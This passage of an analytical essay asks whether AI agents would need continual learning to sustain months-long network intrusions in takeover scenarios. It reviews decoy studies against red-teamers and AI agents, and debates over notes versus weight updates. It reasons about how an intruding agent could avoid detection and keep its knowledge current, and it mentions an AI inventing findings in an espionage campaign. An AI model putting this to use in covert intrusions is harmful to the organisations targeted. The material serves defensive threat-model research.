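An agent that stayed in one network for months would also have to keep its knowledge up to date. Administrators leave, and their successors work different hours. The firm moves its invoices to another server, names a new person to approve payments, or starts monitoring another part of the network. A password change mainly takes away access, but it also means that any notes on which accounts work where are out of date. Firms make most of these changes for ordinary business reasons, without knowing that anyone is inside.

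### How fast knowledge could decay

Suppose 2% of the facts an intruder knows become wrong each day. After t days, the share that still holds is 0.98^t. A plan that depends on five independent facts works only if all five still hold, so its chance of working is that share raised to the fifth power, or 0.98^(5t).

| Days since the intruder last checked | Facts still right | Chance that a five-fact plan works |
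|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 7 | 87% | 49% |
| 21 | 65% | 12% |
| 34 | 50% | 3% |
| 122 | 8.5% | Almost none |

After three weeks, the intruder is still right about most things but would fail about seven times in eight.

The 2% rate is an assumption, and real facts go out of date at different rates. A naming rule may last ten years and a staff rota a week. If half the facts never changed and the other half went wrong at 4% a day, the intruder would still be right about 71% of them after three weeks and 50% after 122 days. Facts also go wrong together. If all five concern one server, they probably all stay true until the firm moves it, so the plan's chance of working after three weeks would be closer to 65% than to 12%.

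The intruder also keeps learning. An agent that noted 20 new facts a day would have 2,440 entries after 122 days, but if 2% of the correct entries went out of date each day, only about 915 would still be right. The number of correct facts could never pass 1,000, because at that point the agent would lose 20 a day, as many as it gained.

Rechecking solves this, and an agent can repeat a check for a few cents, but the defenders may notice it. If each check had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the intruder, rechecking all 2,440 entries once would carry a 91% risk of discovery, while rechecking only the five facts in the plan would carry a 0.5% risk. Some facts are also hard to check, such as whether the security team has begun to read a certain log.

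An agent may also fail to realise that it needs to check. In the test by Asawa and colleagues, for example, queries to the old price column still returned answers after the database migration, but the answers were wrong.

### Red-teamers in a network of decoys

Defenders can also plant false information. A decoy is a fake machine, file or password with no business use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. The best evidence of how decoys affect skilled people comes from the Tularosa study, which Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed. The participants were red-teamers, professionals who attack networks with the owners' permission. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 of the 139 participants.

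Each participant spent a day working alone on a copy of the same simulated network of 50 real machines. They had to find out as much as they could without compromising later operations. For about half of them, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked like real machines in a scan but never let anyone in. Some participants in each group also read a sentence saying that there might be deception on the network.

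| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected attempts to exploit one well-known flaw, average | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Both measures were significantly lower with decoys. Thirteen participants without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six participants with decoys, a difference just short of statistical significance. When participants with decoys typed a command that named a particular machine, they named a fake one 52% of the time.

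Warning people about deception did not help them avoid it. Those who were warned touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for those who weren't, apparently because some went looking for decoys. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also dismissed several real machines as fake, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot". When there were no decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, though some people who received it blamed deception for their failures.

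Every participant on a network with decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. But half the machines were decoys, so anyone who picked five at random would have a 97% chance of touching at least one. A firm with 3,000 devices is unlikely to install 3,000 decoys, so the result may not carry over to large networks.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also compared the groups on many measures and left out most of the comparisons that showed no significant difference, so some of the effects they report may be due to chance. Participants had one day, although more than half said their usual jobs last a week or more. The study therefore shows that decoys make a new network harder to learn, but not whether decoys would fool someone who had known the network for months.

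### Decoys against AI agents

In a written exercise, AI models took bait even more readily than people. In *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models the kind of material an attacker finds while exploring, such as file listings and web traffic, and recorded what they chose to attack. They report that the models chose to attack the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human red-teamers in an earlier study. Models that had called something a trap in their own reasoning still chose to attack it 73% of the time.

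But the models also picked out 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the people. The models may have marked more items overall, which has no consequences in a questionnaire.

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used working attacks instead. Agents based on four models had three attempts at attacking each of 15 web applications with known flaws.

| Defence | Applications exploited, out of 60 pairs of model and application |
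|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 13 fixed decoys | 29 |
| Fake computer with scripted answers | 19 |
| Fake computer with answers written by a language model | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 |

The fixed decoys made no difference. AgentSnare uses a small language model to write new fake files and records as the agent explores, and a program tracks what the agent has seen so that later answers agree with earlier ones. The agents spent half their tool calls inside the decoy. They made 724 valid claims to have completed the attack, and 648 of those were based on evidence from the decoy. Wang and colleagues also tried an attacking agent designed to watch for deception. It based fewer of its claims on fake evidence, but it didn't exploit any of the real applications.

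Decoys planned in advance worked much better when touching one triggered a defensive response. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model read each application's code and planned decoys for it. Once a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a spot the model had marked as risky, the system sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, compromised 20 of 40 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, ARTEX compromised 15 without the defence and none with it.

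Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the copy. In 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine, while Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 runs. How easily false information misleads an agent therefore seems to depend a great deal on the model and harness. Roh and colleagues ran each test only once and didn't compare their system with one that simply blocked suspicious visitors.

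*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of decoys from that of ordinary repairs. A small model with 4 billion weights stole records in all 20 sessions when a test server leaked its real key, and in none once Ghifiardi had closed the leak. Planting a fake key where the leak had been also brought thefts to zero, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than the repair did. But the decoy let the system identify the attacking agent and cut it off in 19 of the 20 sessions. In a separate trial, a legitimate agent also used the fake key, even though it already had the right one.

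Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes another test, of nine deception techniques against seven models in Amazon's cloud. The company has an interest in the result. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the techniques cut attack success by 91% in the best case and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold.

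All of these agents were new to their targets, so the tests don't show how decoys would affect an agent with weeks of notes. Familiarity might even make a decoy more convincing. At the firm that names its live servers after rivers, an agent that had learned the naming rule would have more reason than a newcomer to trust a fake server called Rhine.

### Correcting a false belief

Suppose an intruder mistakenly believes that Rhine holds the payroll backups. How hard the belief is to correct depends on where it is stored.

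A human operator can change her mind as soon as something seems wrong, but she may not. In the Tularosa study, the group that faced decoys without warning received 3,015 failure messages from a single exploit, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants kept retrying because they blamed their tools or themselves. The participant who took real machines for decoys made the opposite mistake. No one can directly delete either false belief from a person's memory.

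A false statement stays in the context window alongside whatever contradicts it, and the model has to weigh the two. The model may doubt one item without doubting related items. In one run, ARTEX correctly reported that a leaked password was a decoy, then listed a secret key from the same file as genuine. Starting a new session removes the false belief, along with everything else the agent hasn't saved.

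A notes file is the easiest to correct, because anyone with access to it can search for "Rhine" and delete the line. But *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an error can outlast its source. An agent sometimes records a claim more confidently than the person who made it, so "Rhine may hold backups" becomes a plain fact. It may also write further notes based on the false one. In one study the survey cites, agents built new skills out of old ones, some of them harmful. Deleting the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while also deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. This cleanup would be much easier if notes recorded where each claim came from.

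The false fact about Rhine isn't stored in the weights as a line that someone could delete. The attacker could train the model on the correction, but Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often can't use a fact when a question approaches it from a different direction than the training text did. A model that has learned to answer "Rhine is a fake" could still name Rhine when asked where the payroll backups are. The attacker could instead return to weights saved before the error. If the model learned the false fact on day 30 and the error was discovered on day 90, that would discard 60 days of learning, unless the attacker had kept the records and trained on a cleaned version of them. Cartridges are also hard to correct, but they are easier to discard.

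Corrections would also be frequent. If 2% of facts went out of date each day, a fifth of the facts in any round of training would be wrong after 11 days.

When many agents share notes, one agent's mistake can spread to all of them. If 100 agents explored separately and each had a 10% chance of believing in Rhine, about ten would be wrong. If they all trusted one file, a single mistaken agent could mislead the other 99, and at least one of the 100 would almost certainly be mistaken. A correction would spread just as quickly, but only after one of them had found the error. New weights also spread errors to every copy that uses them.

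ARTEX already has a shared memory of this kind. In 147 of 176 recorded runs, its tools returned records from other tasks, and Roh and colleagues could not tell whether this helped or misled it. False entries can come from the agent itself as well as from a defender. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude invented some of its findings.

### Making an intruder's knowledge lose value

Defenders could try to make the network change faster. If facts became false at 4% a day instead of 2%, the five-fact plan would have a 1.4% chance of working after three weeks, down from 12%. But employees also depend on familiarity, and renaming servers every month would slow down the firm's own administrators. It makes more sense to change things that the intruder relies on and most staff never think about, such as what the firm monitors. Hardly anyone outside the security team needs to know this, and an intruder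 can't easily check it without taking a risk.

Changing the network and adding decoys should also work better together than separately. The experienced operator at the shipping company found a contract by accessing two machines, while her equally skilled colleague had to access thirty. If each machine they accessed had a 5% chance of being a decoy, she would have a 10% chance of touching at least one and her colleague a 79% chance. When the company moves the contract, she has to search again, and her risk rises towards her colleague's. None of the tests above tried this combination, so the benefit is a prediction from simple arithmetic.

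Planted documents might work especially well against agents, which can read an entire wiki, including pages no employee has opened for years. But the firm's own AI agents may also read those pages and act on them, as Ghifiardi's legitimate agent did. Ghifiardi therefore recommends limited responses that are easy to undo, such as the 15-minute cut-off in that experiment.

Few organisations make much use of decoys yet. In September, the US agency CISA began urging businesses to use them (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers*). In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) reports seeing no major security framework, contract or insurance policy that requires decoys, and argues that security teams keep putting them off for work that seems more urgent. AI could remove part of that obstacle by reducing the time needed for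 planning. Roh and colleagues' system planned the decoys for one application in 7 to 16 minutes, at a cost of a little over $2, though someone still has to respond when an intruder touches one.

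## The argument that continual learning is required

AI agents would need continual learning in the narrow sense, with changes to their weights, if four premises about long intrusions are true:

1. The intrusions in takeover scenarios depend on knowledge of the target that takes weeks to gather.
2. A decisive part of that knowledge cannot be written down.
3. Context windows and retrieval memory cannot carry enough of the rest to make up for the missing part.
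4. Weight updates could supply what is missing.

If every premise except the one about weight updates were true, fixed weights wouldn't be enough, but updating them wouldn't help either. AI agents then couldn't carry out these intrusions until developers found some other method. The argument could do without the premise that some knowledge cannot be written down, because an agent might be unable to hold or find even what it had written down. But the argument would then rest on the present weaknesses of context windows and notes, which developers are reducing. Someone who thought each of the four premises was 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at 41%.

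The best-known writers on continual learning have argued about these points mostly in relation to office work, software and AI research. None of them applies the argument to intrusions, so using their views to judge what an agent could do in a target network takes some guesswork.

### Whether speed and numbers can replace weeks inside

Agents have already taken over unfamiliar test networks in an afternoon and completed real breaches in hours. An AI system that only has to steal something and leave probably doesn't need weeks of learning. The premise that continual learning is required is more plausible if the system has to stay, for example inside a power company to prepare for action months later, because each extra day is another chance to do something the staff find odd.

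Even then, an agent would need less time than a person. Suppose an operator has 92 days of reading and exploring to do and also has to see the accounts department close its books at the end of a month. She can read while she waits, so she needs 92 days. An agent that works 100 times as fast finishes the reading and exploring in less than a day, then waits up to 31 days for the month-end. Working 1,000 times as fast would save less than one more day.

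But an agent can wait for an event without new weights. After one month-end, it can record in a sentence who approved the payments. Having to wait for such events is a good reason to think a long intrusion takes weeks, but not that the knowledge can't be written down. The argument holds only if some knowledge is both slow to learn and impossible to put in a note.

Running many copies of an agent speeds up reading, but the copies must still wait for the month-end. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, which introduces a series of LessWrong posts, gives a more general reason to doubt that adding copies can replace experience. Together, AI agents accumulate research experience much faster than any one person, but when it was written they still weren't as good at research from start to finish as capable people become after years of practice. But the series is about AI research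 and other open-ended office work, and the agents may have lacked ability as well as experience.

Extra copies don't necessarily make an intruder easier to detect. If each copy had a 0.1% chance of setting off an alert on each day of work, one copy working for 100 days and 100 copies working for one day would both have about a 9.5% chance of doing so. But defenders also look for unusual amounts of activity, such as 100 days' worth of reading in one day.

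Copies are more useful to an attacker who doesn't mind which organisation it gets into. Suppose an agent with no familiarity with its targets has a 5% chance of getting into any one defended organisation. An attacker that tries 50 of them has a 92% chance of at least one success. If it must get into one of three particular laboratories, the chance is 14%, and the first failure may alert the other two. A ransomware group can move on to easier victims, but in many takeover scenarios the target is fixed in advance.

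### Handing over a campaign in writing

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has probably done the most to popularise the view that written notes lose something essential. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong for the next student to read. He argues that nobody would learn to play from these instructions, however good they became, but that users have no other way to teach a language model.

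Patel is writing about white-collar work. His video editors are a better comparison for an intrusion than his saxophone example, because playing an instrument, unlike an intrusion, depends largely on the body. The editors improved by noticing small things about what his audience likes, and an operator might similarly notice which requests a company's staff accept without comment.

Patel's most concrete complaint about AI tools is that Claude Code often undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because the compaction summary left out the reason for the change. But someone could have written that reason in one line, so the example shows that the summary was incomplete, not that the knowledge was impossible to express. Patel expects summaries to work worst outside software engineering, which he notes is very text-based, but most of what an intruder sees is also text.

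Human intruders already use written records to hand over campaigns. Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years, and some of its people probably left during that time. The espionage group that Anthropic reported in November 2025 had records that a new operator could use to take over an interrupted intrusion. If people can hand over a campaign with documents, an agent might be able to continue one from its notes.

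The usual reply is that a successor still needs time to settle in. This supports the argument only if the successor spends that time on something other than reading, because an AI agent can do the reading in minutes. If a new operator has read everything and still makes avoidable mistakes for two weeks, she is learning something the documents left out. No public case shows whether successors need the time for reading or for this further learning.

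A human successor also goes through the handover once and keeps whatever she learns afterwards. An agent with fixed weights takes over from its predecessor at the start of every session after the first, so a 122-day intrusion with one session a day would involve 121 handovers. Anything the agent couldn't write down would be lost each time.

But an agent can inherit more than a new human operator, who won't read four months of her predecessor's logs. The agent can search the complete record and load the parts it needs. In several memory tests, complete records worked better than written lessons. The records may also contain knowledge that nobody could put into a note, in the form of a pattern across hundreds of messages, and the model might learn it in context.

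Published accounts of intrusions contain little evidence that success depended on knowledge that can't be written down. The Bangladesh Bank thieves put what they knew about the bank's records into a program, and a Carbanak member who had watched a few transfers could probably have listed the steps. But an intruder's sense of what staff would find odd leaves no trace for investigators to find, so this isn't strong evidence against the premise.

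### Whether context can carry the rest

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks context may be enough for most purposes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said in-context learning is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. His main example was programming, where a new employee might take six months to understand a codebase but a model can read it into its context. He said he rarely hears users complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year.

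Amodei was talking about work in general. His closest comment to the subject of intrusions was a passing remark that AI might have all of its national security implications without continual learning.

Patel objected that a codebase is already a written memory of the project, and few other jobs have one. He also cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done in projects they knew well. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so his first objection is stronger.

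A company's network falls between a codebase and Patel's podcast in how much of the necessary knowledge is written down. Its settings, support tickets and emails are text, but nobody maintains them as a complete description of how the company works. Amodei said a future model could learn the podcast editor's job by studying past edits and interviews and by asking Patel and his staff questions. An intruding agent could study the company's records, but it could seldom question the staff without risking discovery.

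The LessWrong essay that gave the 50-day estimate for notes makes a stronger claim than Amodei does. Its author is fairly confident that context and memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes, including work specific to one company. The author argues that people need lasting changes in the brain because they can keep only about ten things in mind at once, while a model can keep about a dozen novels in its context. The author also distinguishes having the right information, which notes can provide, from becoming more intelligent, which can wait a few months for the next model. The essay is about work in general, but this distinction may suit intrusions better than it suits most jobs, because most knowledge of a single network is information that notes can provide.

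Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that real continual learning gives a learner new ways to think about the world, and that longer contexts and better notes only help it keep track of information. In the discussion below the post, he describes a thought experiment in which developers train a model on text without linear algebra or anything derived from it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books.

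His reason is that the model has to make sense of the textbooks afresh for every token it produces, in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks linear algebra has too many such steps to work through in one pass. The model can write explanations to itself, but its weights don't change, so at the next token the explanations are as unfamiliar as the textbooks were. Studying the same books would change a person's brain, and after a few weeks she would start to understand them.

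A commenter replied that written explanations can do more than this. When the model writes out a conclusion reached in its last layers, its first layers can use that conclusion on the next pass, so understanding might accumulate in the text. Training could also teach the model to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answered that the result would still be just another textbook, but acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment.

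An agent inside a company's network rarely has to learn a new field like linear algebra. Active Directory, invoices, staff rotas and control systems are all in a model's training data. To learn that Danube runs the payroll, the agent only has to combine familiar ideas in a new way, which Byrnes agrees models can do. He also grants that future models might match what a sealed-off group of geniuses could work out in a minute, but not what the group could work out in a century. Even over four months inside a company, an intruder mostly learns facts.

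Byrnes's argument would matter more for a company that had built its own systems over decades, with concepts that made sense only in terms of one another. He says models are more likely to fail in unusual private codebases "with lots of interrelated complexities", which is the closest he comes to discussing a target network. The rest of his argument is about learning in general, and he warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or can't lead to superintelligence.

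*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* raises the same concern about complexity. It says there is a strong case that some parts of effective continual learning need weight updates, because models do badly with a lot of interrelated material in context. But it says major advances in AI may not require a breakthrough in continual learning, and it expresses little confidence about which kind of update will work best.

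The most direct evidence that context and notes fall short is that agents have gained little from experience in tests. The best system that Asawa and colleagues tried captured only about a quarter of the improvement available to it. But the models they tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, and a newer agent with fixed weights has since improved more than the best students over a few rounds of unfamiliar games. Small gains also don't establish that fixed weights kept the agents from learning more.

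An agent might also not need to learn as well as a person if it starts with more skill. Suppose a human operator initially succeeds at 40% of tasks in an unfamiliar network, and over several months learns to avoid 60% of her failures. Her success rate rises to 76%. An agent that starts at 70% and learns to avoid only 25% of its failures reaches 77.5%. This only works where general skill can replace local knowledge. An agent can't use general skill alone to work out, for example, which manager approves payments this month.

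### What weight updates could add

Some researchers think the technical obstacles to updating weights will soon be overcome. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume, provided recent techniques work at larger scale. Both sources are about AI in general.

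Forecasts of when continual learning will be solved vary widely. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by Transformer, reports that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Cursor's frequent retraining of Composer falls well short of such a solution. Amodei said in February that there was a good chance of a solution within one to two years. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In a December 2025 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected early versions of continual learning within a year but thought reaching human level could take another five to ten years.

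An attacker would only need one copy of a model to learn about one organisation over a few months, not a general solution to continual learning. The attacker could then discard the updated weights. Forgetting is therefore less serious than it is for a commercial product, because the copy could lose unrelated knowledge, such as French cooking, without becoming a worse intruder. It would still have to keep its programming ability and its general knowledge of networks.

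A cure for forgetting wouldn't give the agent more evidence about its target, though. Suppose an agent sees four month-ends in a 122-day stay, and the same manager approves the payments each time. By the usual 95% standard, those observations are still consistent with somebody else approving the payments up to 53% of the time. The uncertainty is the same whether the agent writes the observations in a note or trains on them, and a human operator who saw the same four month-ends would face it too.

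Everyday behaviour leaves much more evidence. The twelve administrators at the firm of 2,000 staff would have about 42,000 messages between them over the 87 working days of a median espionage case, or around 10 million tokens. That is ten times what most leading models can hold in context, so training might have a clear advantage here. But an agent could fit 2,000 of those messages in half of a million-token window, and models are good at learning patterns from examples in context. Training would be worthwhile only if the agent could learn much from the other 40,000 messages that it couldn't learn from the first 2,000.

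In a paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Dorovatas and colleagues argue against relying only on context and retrieval or only on weight updates. They say very long contexts take a lot of computation and make models less reliable, while retrieval is sensitive to how people word things and has no good way to discard old entries. They argue that constant weight updates also take a lot of computation, need careful tuning each time and cause forgetting. Even when each update goes into a separate LoRA addition, the additions are hard to merge.

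The paper proposes keeping new facts outside the model and updating its weights only occasionally, while the agent is idle. It compares these updates to the brain replaying memories during sleep. The paper covers AI agents broadly, including robots and video systems, and doesn't discuss intrusions.

Over a long intrusion, occasional weight updates would erode the model's earlier abilities less than frequent ones. If each update loses 0.5% of an earlier ability, monthly updates would leave about 98% of it after four months, compared with 54% for daily updates. If Dorovatas and colleagues are right, context and notes would be enough for an agent to learn a network's facts, and weight updates would help it use those facts more skilfully. That is a much weaker claim than saying an agent can't do the job without weight updates.

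### Which knowledge fits the argument

The argument is strongest for knowledge that meets all four premises. The table gives a rough judgement for five examples, assuming that the agent has the access it needs.

| Knowledge | Takes weeks to gather | Hard to write down | Too much for context and retrieval | Enough evidence to train on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server names and layout | No | No | Rarely | Yes |
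| Who approves payments at month-end | Yes, without old records | No | No | Rarely |
| What the defenders watch | Often | No | No | No |
| How a complicated in-house system works | Sometimes | Partly | Possibly | If it has good records |
| What the staff would find odd | Less with old emails | Yes | Possibly | For everyday requests |

The argument is weakest for names and layout. An agent can read these quickly and needs them to be exact, so a file suits them well. Dorovatas and colleagues point out that plain records are also easy to give to a different model. The argument is nearly as weak for knowing who approves payments. The agent may have to wait to find out, but the answer fits in one line.

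An agent would probably keep track of what the defenders watch better with careful notes that record how sure it is than with continual learning. This knowledge is slow to gather and often uncertain, which might seem to favour continual learning, but an intruder gets so little evidence about what the defenders watch, and they can change it so easily, that the agent would have almost nothing to train on.

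A complicated in-house system is a better case, especially if its concepts depend on one another in the way Byrnes describes. But the agent would need good records of the system to train on, and those records would also make the system easier to learn in context.

The argument is strongest for learning what the staff would find odd. The staff may be unable to explain this, the evidence for it is scattered across thousands of ordinary messages, and an agent that hasn't learned it could reveal itself with a request that breaks no written rule. But if the company keeps a year of old emails, the agent wouldn't have to wait for the evidence to arrive. A single round of training on those emails might teach it most of what months of continual updates would.
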